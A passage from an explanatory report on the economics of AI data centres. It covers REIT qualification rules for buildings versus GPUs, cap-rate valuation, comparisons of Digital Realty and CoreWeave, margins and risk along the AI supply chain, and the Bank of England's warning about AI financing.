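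In return, the company has to stay mainly in the property business. The Internal Revenue Code's *Definition of real estate investment trust* sets the tests on ownership, income and assets, and the U.S. Code's *Taxation of real estate investment trusts and their beneficiaries* sets the payout rule.

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Ownership | At least 100 shareholders, with no small group holding most of the shares |
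| Property income | At least 75% of gross income from property, mainly rents and mortgage interest |
| Passive income | At least 95% of gross income from those sources plus other interest and dividends |
| Assets | At least 75% in property, cash and government securities at the end of each quarter |
| Taxable subsidiaries | No more than 25% of assets (20% before 2026) |
| Payout | Dividends of at least 90% of taxable income, excluding net capital gains |

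A company that breaks the payout rule pays tax that year as an ordinary corporation. Failing an income or asset test is often less serious, because the company can keep its status as a real-estate investment trust if it had a reasonable cause and reports the failure. It usually has six months to fix a problem with its assets.

The definition of rent is narrow. A REIT can't count rent that depends on a tenant's profits, or rent from a company in which it owns 10% or more, so it couldn't take a large stake in its own neocloud tenant and still count that tenant's rent. It can provide customary landlord services, but if other services bring in more than 1% of a property's income, none of that property's income counts as rent. A REIT can avoid this by providing those other services through an independent contractor or a taxable subsidiary.

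### Why the building qualifies and the GPUs don't

The Tax Adviser counts three private rulings, the latest from 2010, in which the US tax authority accepted data-centre buildings as real property. A private ruling protects only the taxpayer who asked for it, but since 2016 all REITs have been able to rely on a Treasury regulation that includes a data centre among its examples (*Definition of real property*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2017).

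In that example, a REIT leases a customised building to a tenant that keeps servers there. The cooling, security, fire-suppression and humidity systems count as real property because they are standard parts of a building, even when the landlord has upgraded them. The backup power and telecommunications systems are tested against eight factors, including how hard they are to remove and whether they will stay when the tenant leaves. Seven of the eight support treating them as real property, so they count too.

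Equipment with an "active function", such as making or converting something, generally doesn't count as real property. Solar panels that sell electricity to the grid fail for this reason, although their land, mounts and buried cable qualify. Panels sized to supply a single building can count as part of that building. An on-site gas plant that serves only its own campus might qualify by the same reasoning, but the regulation gives no such example.

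GPUs do badly on nearly all of these factors. Their owners buy them separately, technicians can remove them without damaging the building, and they earn money by computing rather than by providing space.

A landlord can include some movable equipment in a lease and still count the rent for it as rent from real property, if that rent is no more than 15% of the total. The total is divided between the equipment and the property in proportion to their market values. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) generally applies this test to each lease separately, and above 15% none of the equipment's rent counts.

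The equipment in IREN's cluster for Microsoft cost $5.8 billion and the buildings perhaps $2 billion, so about 74% of the rent would be for equipment. The other 26% would count as rent from real property, well below the required 75%. To keep equipment within the 15% limit, IREN could include only about $350 million of it in the lease, or 6% of what it bought.

A taxable subsidiary could own the GPUs and pay normal corporate tax. The limit on subsidiaries applies to the value of the REIT's shares and other securities in them, which can be reduced by borrowing from outside lenders. If loans covered 80% of IREN's equipment, the subsidiary's shares would be worth about $1.2 billion. That would be 37% of the assets of a REIT that owned only this site, but a small fraction of Digital Realty's.

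Rent that a REIT collects from its own subsidiary generally counts as qualifying income only if other tenants rent at least 90% of the building's leased space. Hotels are exempt from this rule, so a REIT can lease a whole hotel to its subsidiary if an independent company runs it. Data centres have no such exemption, so a REIT could run a GPU cloud as a sideline but not as its main business.

Former bitcoin miners are much closer to qualifying as real-estate investment trusts. Colocation supplied 92% of Core Scientific's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which would pass the 75% income test but not the 95% test, because mining income isn't rent. Once the company stops mining, it could pass both if its services to tenants stay within the limits. As a trust, it would have to pay out most of its taxable income while still borrowing to build.

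### Valuing a building by its income

Property investors usually start from net operating income, which is the income from a building minus the cost of running it. They leave out interest, depreciation, income tax and head-office costs. The capitalisation rate, or cap rate, is one year's net operating income divided by the building's price. An investor who knows the cap rate on recent sales of similar buildings can estimate what another one is worth:

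value = net operating income ÷ cap rate

In the second quarter of 2026, Digital Realty (2026) bought a 64% stake in three fully leased data centres in Northern Virginia. The deal valued the buildings at $7.8 billion, with an expected cap rate of just over 6.5% once they are fully operating. That implies net operating income of about $507 million a year:

$507 million ÷ 0.065 = $7.8 billion

With 288 megawatts of IT capacity, the buildings would earn about $147 per kilowatt per month after running costs. This is plausible, since CBRE puts rents for large tenants in the area at $160 to $185.

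A small change in the cap rate has a large effect on value. At 7.5%, the same buildings would be worth $6.8 billion, or 13% less. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.19% in early January 2026 to 5.29% at the end of September, according to *The Rate Hike Lands Where the Lease and the Loan Disagree* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If the cap rate rose by the same 1.1 percentage points, the value would fall by about 14%. Higher rents can make up for this, but only for owners whose leases come up for renewal before their debt does. Digital Realty renewed some large leases at rents 66.7% higher.

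Dividing a building's annual income by the cap rate to value it assumes that the income never ends. At a cap rate of 6.5% and with level rent, the first six years of income make up only 31% of the building's value. The other 69% comes from later years, when most GPUs bought today may be earning very little.

### Why the same formula fails for a GPU

In the earlier GB300 example, a GPU rented at $4.00 an hour for every hour of the year earns about $28,900 after building rent and electricity. The table shows three ways to value that income.

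| Assumption about later income | Value of one GPU |
|---|---|
| It stays level forever, at a 6.5% cap rate | $445,000 |
| It stays level for six years and then stops, for a 10% return | $126,000 |
| Rent falls 15% a year for six years and income then stops, for a 10% return | $84,000 |

The GPU costs $78,900 to install. An investor who used the building's cap rate would value the GPU at more than five times that amount, while one who expected rents to fall would see only a small profit before storage and staff costs.

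The value of level income that stops after n years is the annual income divided by c, the factor in the formula for the required rent. At a 10% return, c is 0.23 with six years left and 0.40 with three. A GPU on a six-year contract with level rent therefore loses about 43% of its value in the first three years, falling to $72,000. A building with level rent would keep its value if the cap rate stayed the same.

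REITs report funds from operations (FFO), which is profit with property depreciation added back and gains on property sales removed. In the second quarter, Digital Realty reported net income for common shareholders of $443 million and FFO of $982 million. Depreciation accounted for most of the difference.

Adding depreciation back to earnings is reasonable if buildings need much less spending than the depreciation charge implies. Digital Realty expects to spend $400 million to $425 million in 2026 on the improvements and leasing needed to maintain its current revenue. That is about a fifth of its property depreciation, though the share may rise as newer buildings need replacement cooling and electrical equipment.

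The same adjustment would turn CoreWeave's $740 million loss in the first quarter of 2026 into a positive figure of about $400 million. But CoreWeave will have to replace its chips to maintain its revenue, so that figure would greatly overstate what its shareholders could take out of the business.

### Digital Realty and CoreWeave compared

Data-centre REITs were growing quickly in late 2026. SmartArena's *Digital Realty v treťom štvrťroku 2026 zvýšil Core FFO na 2,10 USD* (2026) reports that Digital Realty's third-quarter revenue rose 21% to $1.9 billion. Its core funds from operations (FFO), which leave out unusual items, rose from $1.89 to $2.10 per share. Equinix (2026) announced record bookings worth $533 million a year, up 35%, and said prices were strengthening.

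| | Digital Realty | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Main assets | Buildings that last for decades | GPUs, depreciated over six years |
| Length of large contracts | Usually 10 to 15 years | Mostly two to five years |
| Debt compared with yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation | 4.7 times, June 2026 | About 6.2 times, March 2026 |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 6%, second quarter | 23%, third quarter |
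| Interest rate | 4.5% to 5.5% expected on new debt | 7.9% average, third quarter |
| Dividend | $1.22 per share each quarter | None |
| Planned capital spending in 2026 | About 65% of revenue, excluding land | Nearly three times revenue |
| Recent price changes | Renewal rents up 25.4%, second quarter | Older GPUs up 30% to 50%, third quarter |

Digital Realty and CoreWeave have fairly similar debt multiples, but they handle repayment differently. About $17.0 billion of Digital Realty's $18.6 billion of debt is unsecured, and the company can expect to refinance much of it because its buildings will still be earning rent when the debt comes due. CoreWeave has to repay most of its GPU loans while the chips are still valuable, which uses up cash that a REIT could pay to its shareholders.

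Digital Realty's fourth-quarter dividend, reported in EconoTimes' *Digital Realty Authorizes Fourth-Quarter Dividends for Four Stock Groups* (2026), equals 58% of its third-quarter core FFO per share and is more than twice the company's accounting profit. Both figures are compatible with the 90% rule because the rule applies to taxable income, which is calculated after depreciation. A REIT can therefore keep a good part of its cash, though often not enough to expand quickly. Digital Realty raised another $2.5 billion by selling shares in the first half of 2026.

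REIT status would do little for CoreWeave now, even if its GPUs qualified, because a company that loses money owes little income tax.

The two companies also use "backlog" differently. Digital Realty's record $2.5 billion is one year's base rent on signed leases that have not started, including its partners' shares. CoreWeave's $132.5 billion is everything it expects to collect over the life of its contracts. If Digital Realty's new leases averaged 12 years, its backlog by CoreWeave's definition would be about $30 billion.

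Digital Realty, a real-estate investment trust, has more than 300 data centres in over 30 countries, while CoreWeave got 40% of its revenue from one customer in the first half of 2026. But large AI leases are also making the trust's new business more concentrated. In the third quarter it signed leases worth a record $855 million in annual rent, and two hyperscale leases signed in July account for $410 million of that, or nearly half.

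### Where the likeness to property holds

A company that leases out AI buildings is mostly a property company, whatever its tax status. It collects contracted rent, borrows against its tenants' promises to pay, and owns sites that are valuable because of their location and access to power. Digital Realty paid about $475 million for land near Kansas City that could support up to two gigawatts of utility power, or roughly $240,000 per megawatt. Core Scientific paid about $540,000 per megawatt in Hunt County, where the grid operator has already approved a connection schedule. Hunt County's more certain connection probably explains some of the difference.

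Bajarin argues that former miners may have the most durable business in the sector. That seems right for a landlord with several strong tenants, but less so for Core Scientific while it depends on CoreWeave.

AI data centres are also less adaptable than warehouses. Analysys Mason warns that a new tenant may need a costly refit because liquid cooling isn't fully standardised, although tenants often pay for much of that equipment themselves. Some neoclouds accept buildings with less backup power in return for lower rent, but those buildings may be harder to lease later to a bank or hospital that can't tolerate interruptions.

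A neocloud also owns something like property if it holds a long lease signed when rents were lower. CoreWeave pays Core Scientific an average of $120 per kilowatt per month over 12 years, while AMD agreed to an average of $147 over 15 years. If both rents rise 3% a year, the longer term accounts for about $7 of the $27 difference. On 590 megawatts, the remaining $20 is worth roughly $140 million a year to CoreWeave, an advantage it can keep through several generations of chips.

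### Aircraft leasing

Aircraft lessors rent out movable assets that age. A lessor buys a jet, leases it to an airline for perhaps eight years, and then has to find another airline, which usually pays less. AerCap, the largest lessor, generally assumes that a passenger jet will last 25 years and keep 15% of its value. GPU owners also have to find a second customer for an older machine.

An airline that leases a plane normally supplies its own crew and maintenance, whereas a neocloud runs the machines for its customer. Broadcom's chip leases with Anthropic are therefore closer to aircraft leasing than CoreWeave's contracts are, because Broadcom supplies the equipment and other companies operate it.

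Jets also become obsolete much more slowly than GPUs. Airbus advertised fuel savings of 15% to 20% for the A320neo, which entered service nearly 28 years after the original A320. A new generation of GPUs often cuts the cost of computing by much more than that only two years after the previous one.

Jets are easier to resell as well. They can fly to a new customer almost anywhere, while few buildings can take a GB300 rack.

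Governments can restrict both aircraft and GPU leasing. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions forced aircraft lessors to end their Russian leases, and hundreds of their planes remained in Russia. The US rule on remote access to GPUs is milder because owners keep their machines.

### Power plants with one buyer

A cluster built for one customer has more in common with a solar farm that sells all its electricity to one utility than with a real-estate investment trust. The solar company typically signs a contract of about 20 years and borrows against it through a special-purpose vehicle, much as a neocloud borrows against its customer's contract.

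The buyer's credit can matter more than how well the plant works. When the Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, rating agencies cut the bonds of Topaz Solar Farms to junk because PG&E was its only customer, even though the solar farm was working normally. PG&E eventually kept its power contracts, but an AI developer in bankruptcy might drop its leases if it could rent newer GPUs for less.

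When the contract ends, a solar farm's owner is in a better position than a GPU owner. A kilowatt-hour from an old solar farm is as useful as one from a new farm at the same time and place, while an hour on an old GPU produces less computing than an hour on a new one. The table shows how much of each asset's life a typical first contract covers, based on rough lifespans.

| Asset | Useful life | First contract | Share of life covered |
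|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building | 40 years | 10 to 15 years | 25% to 38% |
| Passenger jet | 25 years | 8 years | 32% |
| Solar farm | 30 years | 20 years | 67% |
| GPU on a long contract | 6 years | 5 years | 83% |
| GPU on a shorter contract | 6 years | 3 years | 50% |

The best comparison for a leased GPU depends on its contract. On a five-year contract, the first customer pays for most of the GPU's useful life, so the owner and its lenders depend mainly on that customer's credit, as they do with a solar farm. On a three-year contract, they also need a second customer, as an aircraft lessor does. CoreWeave's loan of August 2026 is closer to aircraft finance because it lasts about two years longer than the average contract behind it. GPUs rented by the hour are more like hotel rooms because their owner has to keep finding new customers.

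## Where the value and the risk sit in the AI supply chain

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia kept 67 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit. In its third quarter, CoreWeave kept less than six cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit and owed 23 cents in interest.

### Margins at each layer

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells. Operating margin is the share left after also deducting research, administration and other operating expenses, but not interest or tax.

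| Layer | Company and period | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia, August to October 2026 | 74.8% | 67% |
| Landlord | Core Scientific's colocation business, second quarter of 2026 | 79%, excluding electricity | – |
| Landlord | TeraWulf's forecast for Lake Mariner, August 2025 | 85% | About 69% (estimate) |
| Neocloud | CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | – | 5.7% |
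| Hyperscaler's cloud arm | Amazon Web Services, third quarter of 2025 | – | 35% |
| AI developer | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | – | 15%, adjusted |

Nvidia had operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, an operating margin of about 67%. That margin may have peaked. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer, and its revenue and expense forecasts imply that its operating margin would fall to about 63%. The likely causes are rising memory prices and the cost of launching a new generation of chips.

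A rough estimate of the landlord's operating margin is 69% before head-office costs. TeraWulf expected to keep $315 million of its $370 million annual rent after site costs. Spreading $1.8 billion of construction costs over 30 years subtracts another $60 million a year, leaving $255 million.

CoreWeave's margin is improving. CoreWeave (2026) reported an operating loss of $49 million in the second quarter and earned $207 million in the third. Its adjusted margin, which leaves out some expenses, doubled to 10.4%. But Global Data Center Hub points out that this margin was 15.9% a year earlier, before the large price increases of 2026. The cost of rapid expansion probably explains much of the decline from that level.

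Gross margins are a poor way to compare these companies. CoreWeave's was about 74% in 2024, almost the same as Nvidia's, but only because it excludes most of the depreciation on the GPUs that CoreWeave rents out. CoreWeave records that depreciation separately, under "technology and infrastructure". Core Scientific's 79% would be about 59% if its revenue included the electricity it passes on to tenants at cost.

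The operating margins are also hard to compare. Anthropic's 15% is an adjusted figure, so CoreWeave's 10.4% is the fairer comparison. Amazon's 35% is a year older than the figures for Nvidia, CoreWeave and Anthropic, and it covers all its cloud services, including storage and databases. Carpinelli and colleagues note that hyperscalers do not publish separate profits for AI. Amazon may well earn less on rented GPUs than on older services.

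Margins also don't reflect how much money a company must invest. TeraWulf's estimated annual operating profit is about 14% of the cost of the buildings. CoreWeave's annualised third-quarter operating profit is less than 2% of its $46.9 billion of debt, and that debt costs it 7.9% a year. The comparison is harsh on CoreWeave because some of the borrowed money paid for machines that were not yet running. Nvidia mostly avoids such heavy investment because other companies own the factories that make its chips.

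### Who gets paid from a $4 GPU-hour

The earlier GB300 example illustrates how one hour's rent is divided among the companies involved. The GPU costs $78,900 to install and rents for $4.00 an hour on a six-year contract, July's market rate. Suppose again that Nvidia receives $50,000 of the installed cost and earns a 75% gross margin on it.

| Share of the hourly rent | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's gross profit | $0.71 |
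| Nvidia's costs and all other equipment suppliers | $0.79 |
| A 10% return for the neocloud's lenders and shareholders | $0.57 |
| Building rent | $0.50 |
| Electricity | $0.19 |
| Surplus for the neocloud, before storage and staff | $1.24 |

At this rent the neocloud gets the largest share, which is why so many companies have entered the business. But its surplus is the only amount in the table that changes with the rent. If the neocloud had signed at $2.50 instead, it would fall 26 cents short of the 10% return. It also has to wait six years for its surplus, while Nvidia gets its 71 cents when it delivers the machine.

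CoreWeave's low margin is consistent with the generous surplus in this example, because much of its revenue comes from contracts it signed when GPU rents were lower. A neocloud signing new contracts in 2026 could charge much more. If GPU rents stay high, CoreWeave's margin should improve as old contracts expire. Its building rents will rise more slowly, because it has fixed many of them for 12 years.

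### What gives each company bargaining power

Nvidia's advantage comes more from the lack of good substitutes than from long waits for its chips. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) reports that by June 2026, a buyer could order servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs for a 10% to 20% deposit and receive them in 8 to 16 weeks. Used H100s were harder to find because their owners preferred to keep renting them out. Carpinelli and colleagues describe each main part of the hardware industry as an oligopoly, protected by the enormous cost of factories and by expertise that rivals struggle to copy.

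Hyperscalers can put some pressure on Nvidia by designing their own chips, but neoclouds can't. Nvidia has had to guarantee some of the neoclouds' payments to keep them buying. Those guarantees are in effect a discount, although Nvidia still reports the full price of the chips as revenue.

Landlords have electrical power to sell. Bajarin estimates in *Neoclouds* that generating capacity costs about $4 million per usable megawatt, excluding transmission lines and the building. He puts landlords' revenue at $1.2 million to $2.3 million per megawatt a year, compared with $7 million to $13 million for companies that also own the GPUs. But a landlord can bargain hard only when it signs a lease. Once it has agreed to a 12-year term with small annual rent increases, a power shortage helps the tenant more than the landlord.

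Hyperscalers can borrow more cheaply than neoclouds. Burch and Margulies put interest rates at 9% for established neoclouds and 11% or more for newcomers, while Meta's five-year bonds yielded about 5% in July. If each company borrowed the whole price of the GB300, repaid it over five years and ran its machines equally well, Meta could charge 26 cents an hour less than an established neocloud and 40 cents less than a newcomer.

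AI developers bring the customers, and computing is their largest cost, so they bargain harder over its price than an ordinary software company would. Burch and Margulies report that many prefer "bare metal", meaning GPUs without the cloud company's software, which makes it easier to switch suppliers. They have less choice in a shortage. Fortune reported that CoreWeave's chief executive told investors in August that the company's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out".

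Burch and Margulies also repeat an estimate from brokers that demand exceeds supply by 50 to 1. This is almost certainly too high, because a customer who asks several brokers for the same cluster is counted more than once. Margulies runs American Compute, which sells computing capacity, and Burch works for an investment firm, so both have an interest in the sector. Their main conclusion goes against that interest, because they expect profits to shrink and small neoclouds to merge or close within three to five years.

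Neoclouds will be in the weakest position of these companies once the shortage ends. They buy chips from a dominant supplier, rent space from landlords that have scarce electricity, and compete with hyperscalers that are often their largest customers. Their advantages are speed and skill at running large clusters, and customers will pay less for speed when they have more choice. An analyst quoted by Dina called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" the day after it raised its forecast. That seems right about CoreWeave's position in the supply chain, but such a company can still make good money during a long shortage.

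### Who bears each risk

The table compares three arrangements. In the first, an AI developer signs a five-year take-or-pay contract. In the second, the neocloud rents GPUs out for a few months at a time. In the third, the contracts are also short, but a guarantor such as Nvidia has promised to buy unsold hours at a set price.

| Risk | Long take-or-pay contract | Short contract | Guaranteed contract |
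|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | Neocloud mainly, and the developer if it needs the capacity | Neocloud | Neocloud, because the guarantor pays only for working machines |
| Unsold capacity | Developer | Neocloud | Guarantor, at the guaranteed price |
| Falling rents | Developer until the contract ends, then neocloud | Neocloud | Neocloud down to the guaranteed price, then guarantor |
| Obsolescence | Developer until the contract ends, then neocloud | Neocloud | Guarantor until the guarantee ends, then neocloud |
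| Tenant default | Neocloud, then its lenders | Neocloud, but only for a few months of rent | Guarantor, once the hours are unsold |
| Refinancing | Neocloud, mainly on debt that outlasts the contract | Neocloud and its lenders | Neocloud, on debt that outlasts the guarantee |

The landlord hardly appears in the three cases because its tenant owes the rent in each. But the landlord loses rent and pays extra interest if the building is late, and it has to find a new tenant if the neocloud fails.

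A long contract makes the neocloud depend on one customer's credit. With short contracts, no single default matters much, but a general fall in rents reduces income from the whole fleet within months.

Bajarin adds that a strong contract can protect a project without doing much for the neocloud's shareholders. The lenders might be repaid in full while almost nothing is left for shareholders. A shareholder therefore needs to know whether the customer can pay and how much of each payment goes to interest and principal.

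### When a developer stops paying

In the earlier example of a neocloud with 10,000 GPUs, the developer pays $185 million a year, or $2.11 per GPU-hour. Each year, the neocloud pays $44 million in building rent, $17 million for electricity and other running costs, and $95 million on its loan. It keeps the remaining $29 million.

At the start of the third year, the developer stops paying. It owes $555 million under the contract, and the neocloud owes its lenders $254 million. The neocloud has received $58 million on the $100 million it invested.

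Suppose the GPUs sit idle for three months before a new customer rents all of them until the end of the fifth year. The new rent is either $2.64 an hour, 25% above the old rate, or about $1.06, half the old rate. The figures below cover all three remaining years and exclude the value of the GPUs at the end.

| Years three to five | Rents 25% higher | Rents halved |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the new customer | $636 million | $254 million |
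| Building rent and running costs | −$179 million | −$179 million |
| Available for the loan | $457 million | $76 million |
| Loan payments due | $285 million | $285 million |
| Surplus or shortfall | +$172 million | −$209 million |

**If rents are higher**, the neocloud ends up with $172 million, about twice the $87 million it would have kept if the developer had gone on paying. The lenders and the landlord receive everything they are due. But the neocloud has to find about $35 million for the loan and the building during the three idle months, and without that cash it could default on a profitable project. A guarantor might have to pay the $35 million, but nothing after that.

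This case is also less likely, because a developer with a contract below the market rate could sublet the GPUs at a profit instead of defaulting, if the contract allowed it. Even in bankruptcy, a US court can often let a company sell such a contract to someone else. The gain might then go to the developer's creditors, and the neocloud would keep collecting $2.11.

**If rents are halved**, the project can pay the landlord and the electricity bill but only about a quarter of what it owes the lenders. The neocloud gets nothing more from the project and loses $42 million of its original investment. If the loan is non-recourse, the lenders take over the GPUs and bear the $209 million shortfall.

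They can recover some of it. The project company can claim roughly $300 million of lost income from the developer. If the developer's creditors get ten cents on the dollar, the claim is worth $30 million, which may take years to arrive. Selling the GPUs after the fifth year might also raise some money. A large prepayment at the start would have helped more, because the neocloud would have borrowed less.

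The landlord still receives its $44 million a year. The lenders want the rent paid because the GPUs can't earn anything without a building. That would change only if the GPUs rented for less than about 70 cents an hour, because running them would then lose money.

If a guarantee covered running costs and loan payments, the guarantor would pay the $209 million and the lenders would lose nothing. If it covered only the building rent, like Google's at Lake Mariner, the guarantor would pay nothing in either case, because a rent guarantee protects the landlord and the landlord's lenders, who have lost nothing here.

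Most of CoreWeave's lenders have more protection than those in the non-recourse example. Global Data Center Hub reports that $41.6 billion of CoreWeave's debt, or 89%, is recourse to the company, so those lenders can claim against CoreWeave itself if a project fails. But one large customer's default could then reduce the money available to every other lender, including those whose own projects are healthy.

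If such a default bankrupted the neocloud, the landlord could lose its tenant. A bankrupt company in the United States can usually abandon its leases, and the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent. With ten years left on the lease at $44 million a year, the landlord could claim about $66 million of the remaining $440 million. It could lease the building again, but it would have to keep paying its own loan until it found a new tenant.

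The lenders start to lose money well before rents halve. If the GPUs sit idle for three months, the new customer has to pay at least $1.92 an hour, only 9% less than the developer paid, to cover the remaining costs and the loan. Rents are also likely to be falling when a developer fails, since failure is most likely when demand for AI is weak. Leasing out thousands of GPUs at once can require a further discount, as SpaceX found with the H200s that Anthropic gave up.

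### Rising GPU rents and falling token prices

AI developers rent GPUs and sell tokens, and in 2026 GPU rents rose while token prices fell. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, compared GPU rents from Silicon Data with token prices from Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards. He attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper downloadable models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge and the gap is growing.

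EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives monthly figures without naming their source.

| Change from October to November 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Paid token use | +79% |
| Average price per token | −39% |
| Total spending on tokens | +8% |
| A100 rent, excluding hyperscalers | +4.4% |
| H100 rent, excluding hyperscalers | +6.7% |
| B200 rent, excluding hyperscalers | +10.9% |

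(Ornn's B200 price fell during November, but the month's average could still have been higher than October's, because prices climbed through much of the autumn.)

A company that rents GPUs to run models can use these figures to work out how much more productive its machines need to be. To keep rent at the same share of revenue:

required increase in tokens per GPU-hour = change in GPU rent ÷ change in token price = 1.109 ÷ 0.61 = 1.82

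To keep its rental cost per token unchanged, a company renting B200s at the new price would need 82% more tokens from each GPU-hour than a month earlier. Software improvements rarely achieve that in a month, so on these numbers developers and inference companies appear to be under heavy cost pressure.

However, the average price exaggerates the squeeze because it weights each model by the tokens customers use. If customers move from an expensive model to a cheap one, the average falls even when no developer has cut a price. EconoTimes mentions higher use of two "Flash" models, from Tencent and DeepSeek, and developers normally give that name to small, cheap models. A small model also produces far more tokens per GPU-hour, so the change in models alone may account for part of the 82%.

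Optimists reply with the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist, argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the total amount burned, because cheaper energy would find new uses. Token use has grown as prices have fallen. Phillips accepts this but objects that a developer pays its rent in dollars, and spending on AI has slowed sharply. EconoTimes' figures show monthly spending growth falling from 40% to 8%. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest.

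Phillips is right that revenue matters more than token counts. But growth of 8% a month would still multiply spending by two and a half in a year, so a slowdown to that rate is far from a decline. One month is also too short to show a trend, and Ramp's data cover only its own customers, mainly American businesses.

His conclusion that costs exceed prices doesn't follow from two price indices, which show the direction of each price but not how many tokens a GPU produces or what developers pay for it. The large developers rent much of their capacity on long contracts at older, lower rates. Anthropic still had a positive adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, although computing took a larger share of its revenue than in the second.

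Financial pressure is probably greatest on small inference companies that rent at current prices and mostly run downloadable models, because any competitor can offer the same models. They will be unable to afford their GPUs long before Anthropic is. If many of them rent fewer GPUs, neoclouds with short contracts will lose income first, and those with five-year contracts will be affected only at renewal. Nvidia's sales would fall once neoclouds stopped ordering.

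GPU rents and token prices can't diverge forever. Either rents must fall, or each GPU must produce enough extra tokens to make up for lower token prices. Rents had begun to fall by late November, which may be the first sign that developers' ability to pay is limiting what GPU owners can charge. New supply would also lower rents, and the evidence does not yet distinguish between the two explanations.

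### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that this financing ties together more parts of the global financial system, making losses in one more likely to spread to others. It attributed recent market volatility partly to repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings, along with energy prices and worries about government debt.

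The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. Chip makers and data-centre operators are also borrowing heavily. This borrowing is blurring the common distinction, which Global Data Center Hub draws, between neoclouds that borrow and hyperscalers that pay out of their own cash flow.

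Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that the Bank put the total potential exposure of the hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) at just over $4 trillion. This includes their existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. It is not an estimate of losses, because the companies will get buildings and chips for much of the money and may never have to pay on the guarantees. Many of these commitments also appear as a supplier's backlog or as security for a landlord's loan, so adding them to other companies' totals would count some of the money twice.

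Different investors hold each kind of debt:

| Debt | Typical holders | Source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds | Insurers, pension funds and bond funds | The whole company's income |
| Data-centre construction loans | Banks, which may sell part of them | The tenant's rent |
| Loans secured on GPUs | Private credit funds and banks, with insurers more likely to buy highly rated ones | The customer's contract |
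| Neoclouds' unsecured bonds | High-yield bond funds, and hedge funds for convertible notes | Whatever is left after the secured lenders |

Some holders of AI debt are publicly known. The investment manager Pimco reportedly took about $18 billion of the bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus. CoreWeave's $7.5 billion loan in 2024 came mainly from investment firms led by Blackstone and Magnetar, and CDPQ, which manages public pension money in Quebec, was also a lender. Losses on AI debt could therefore reach retirement savers who have never bought shares in an AI company.

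It is hard to find out who would bear a particular loss, because a bank can sell part of a loan or pay other investors to cover its losses, as JPMorgan and Citigroup were trying to do in November. An insurer might hold Meta's own bonds, the Hyperion bonds and part of a GPU loan backed by a Meta contract. These debts have different borrowers, but all three depend on Meta. If the insurer also owns Nvidia shares, a cut in Meta's spending could hurt all four investments at once.

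The Bank found that stress had so far spread little between markets and that Britain's financial system had been resilient. But falling share and bond prices test the system much less than a large default would. In the example above, the lenders recovered about a quarter of their remaining payments when rents halved. A bank could easily absorb that loss on a single $400 million loan, but it would be in more trouble if many of its borrowers depended on the same few developers.
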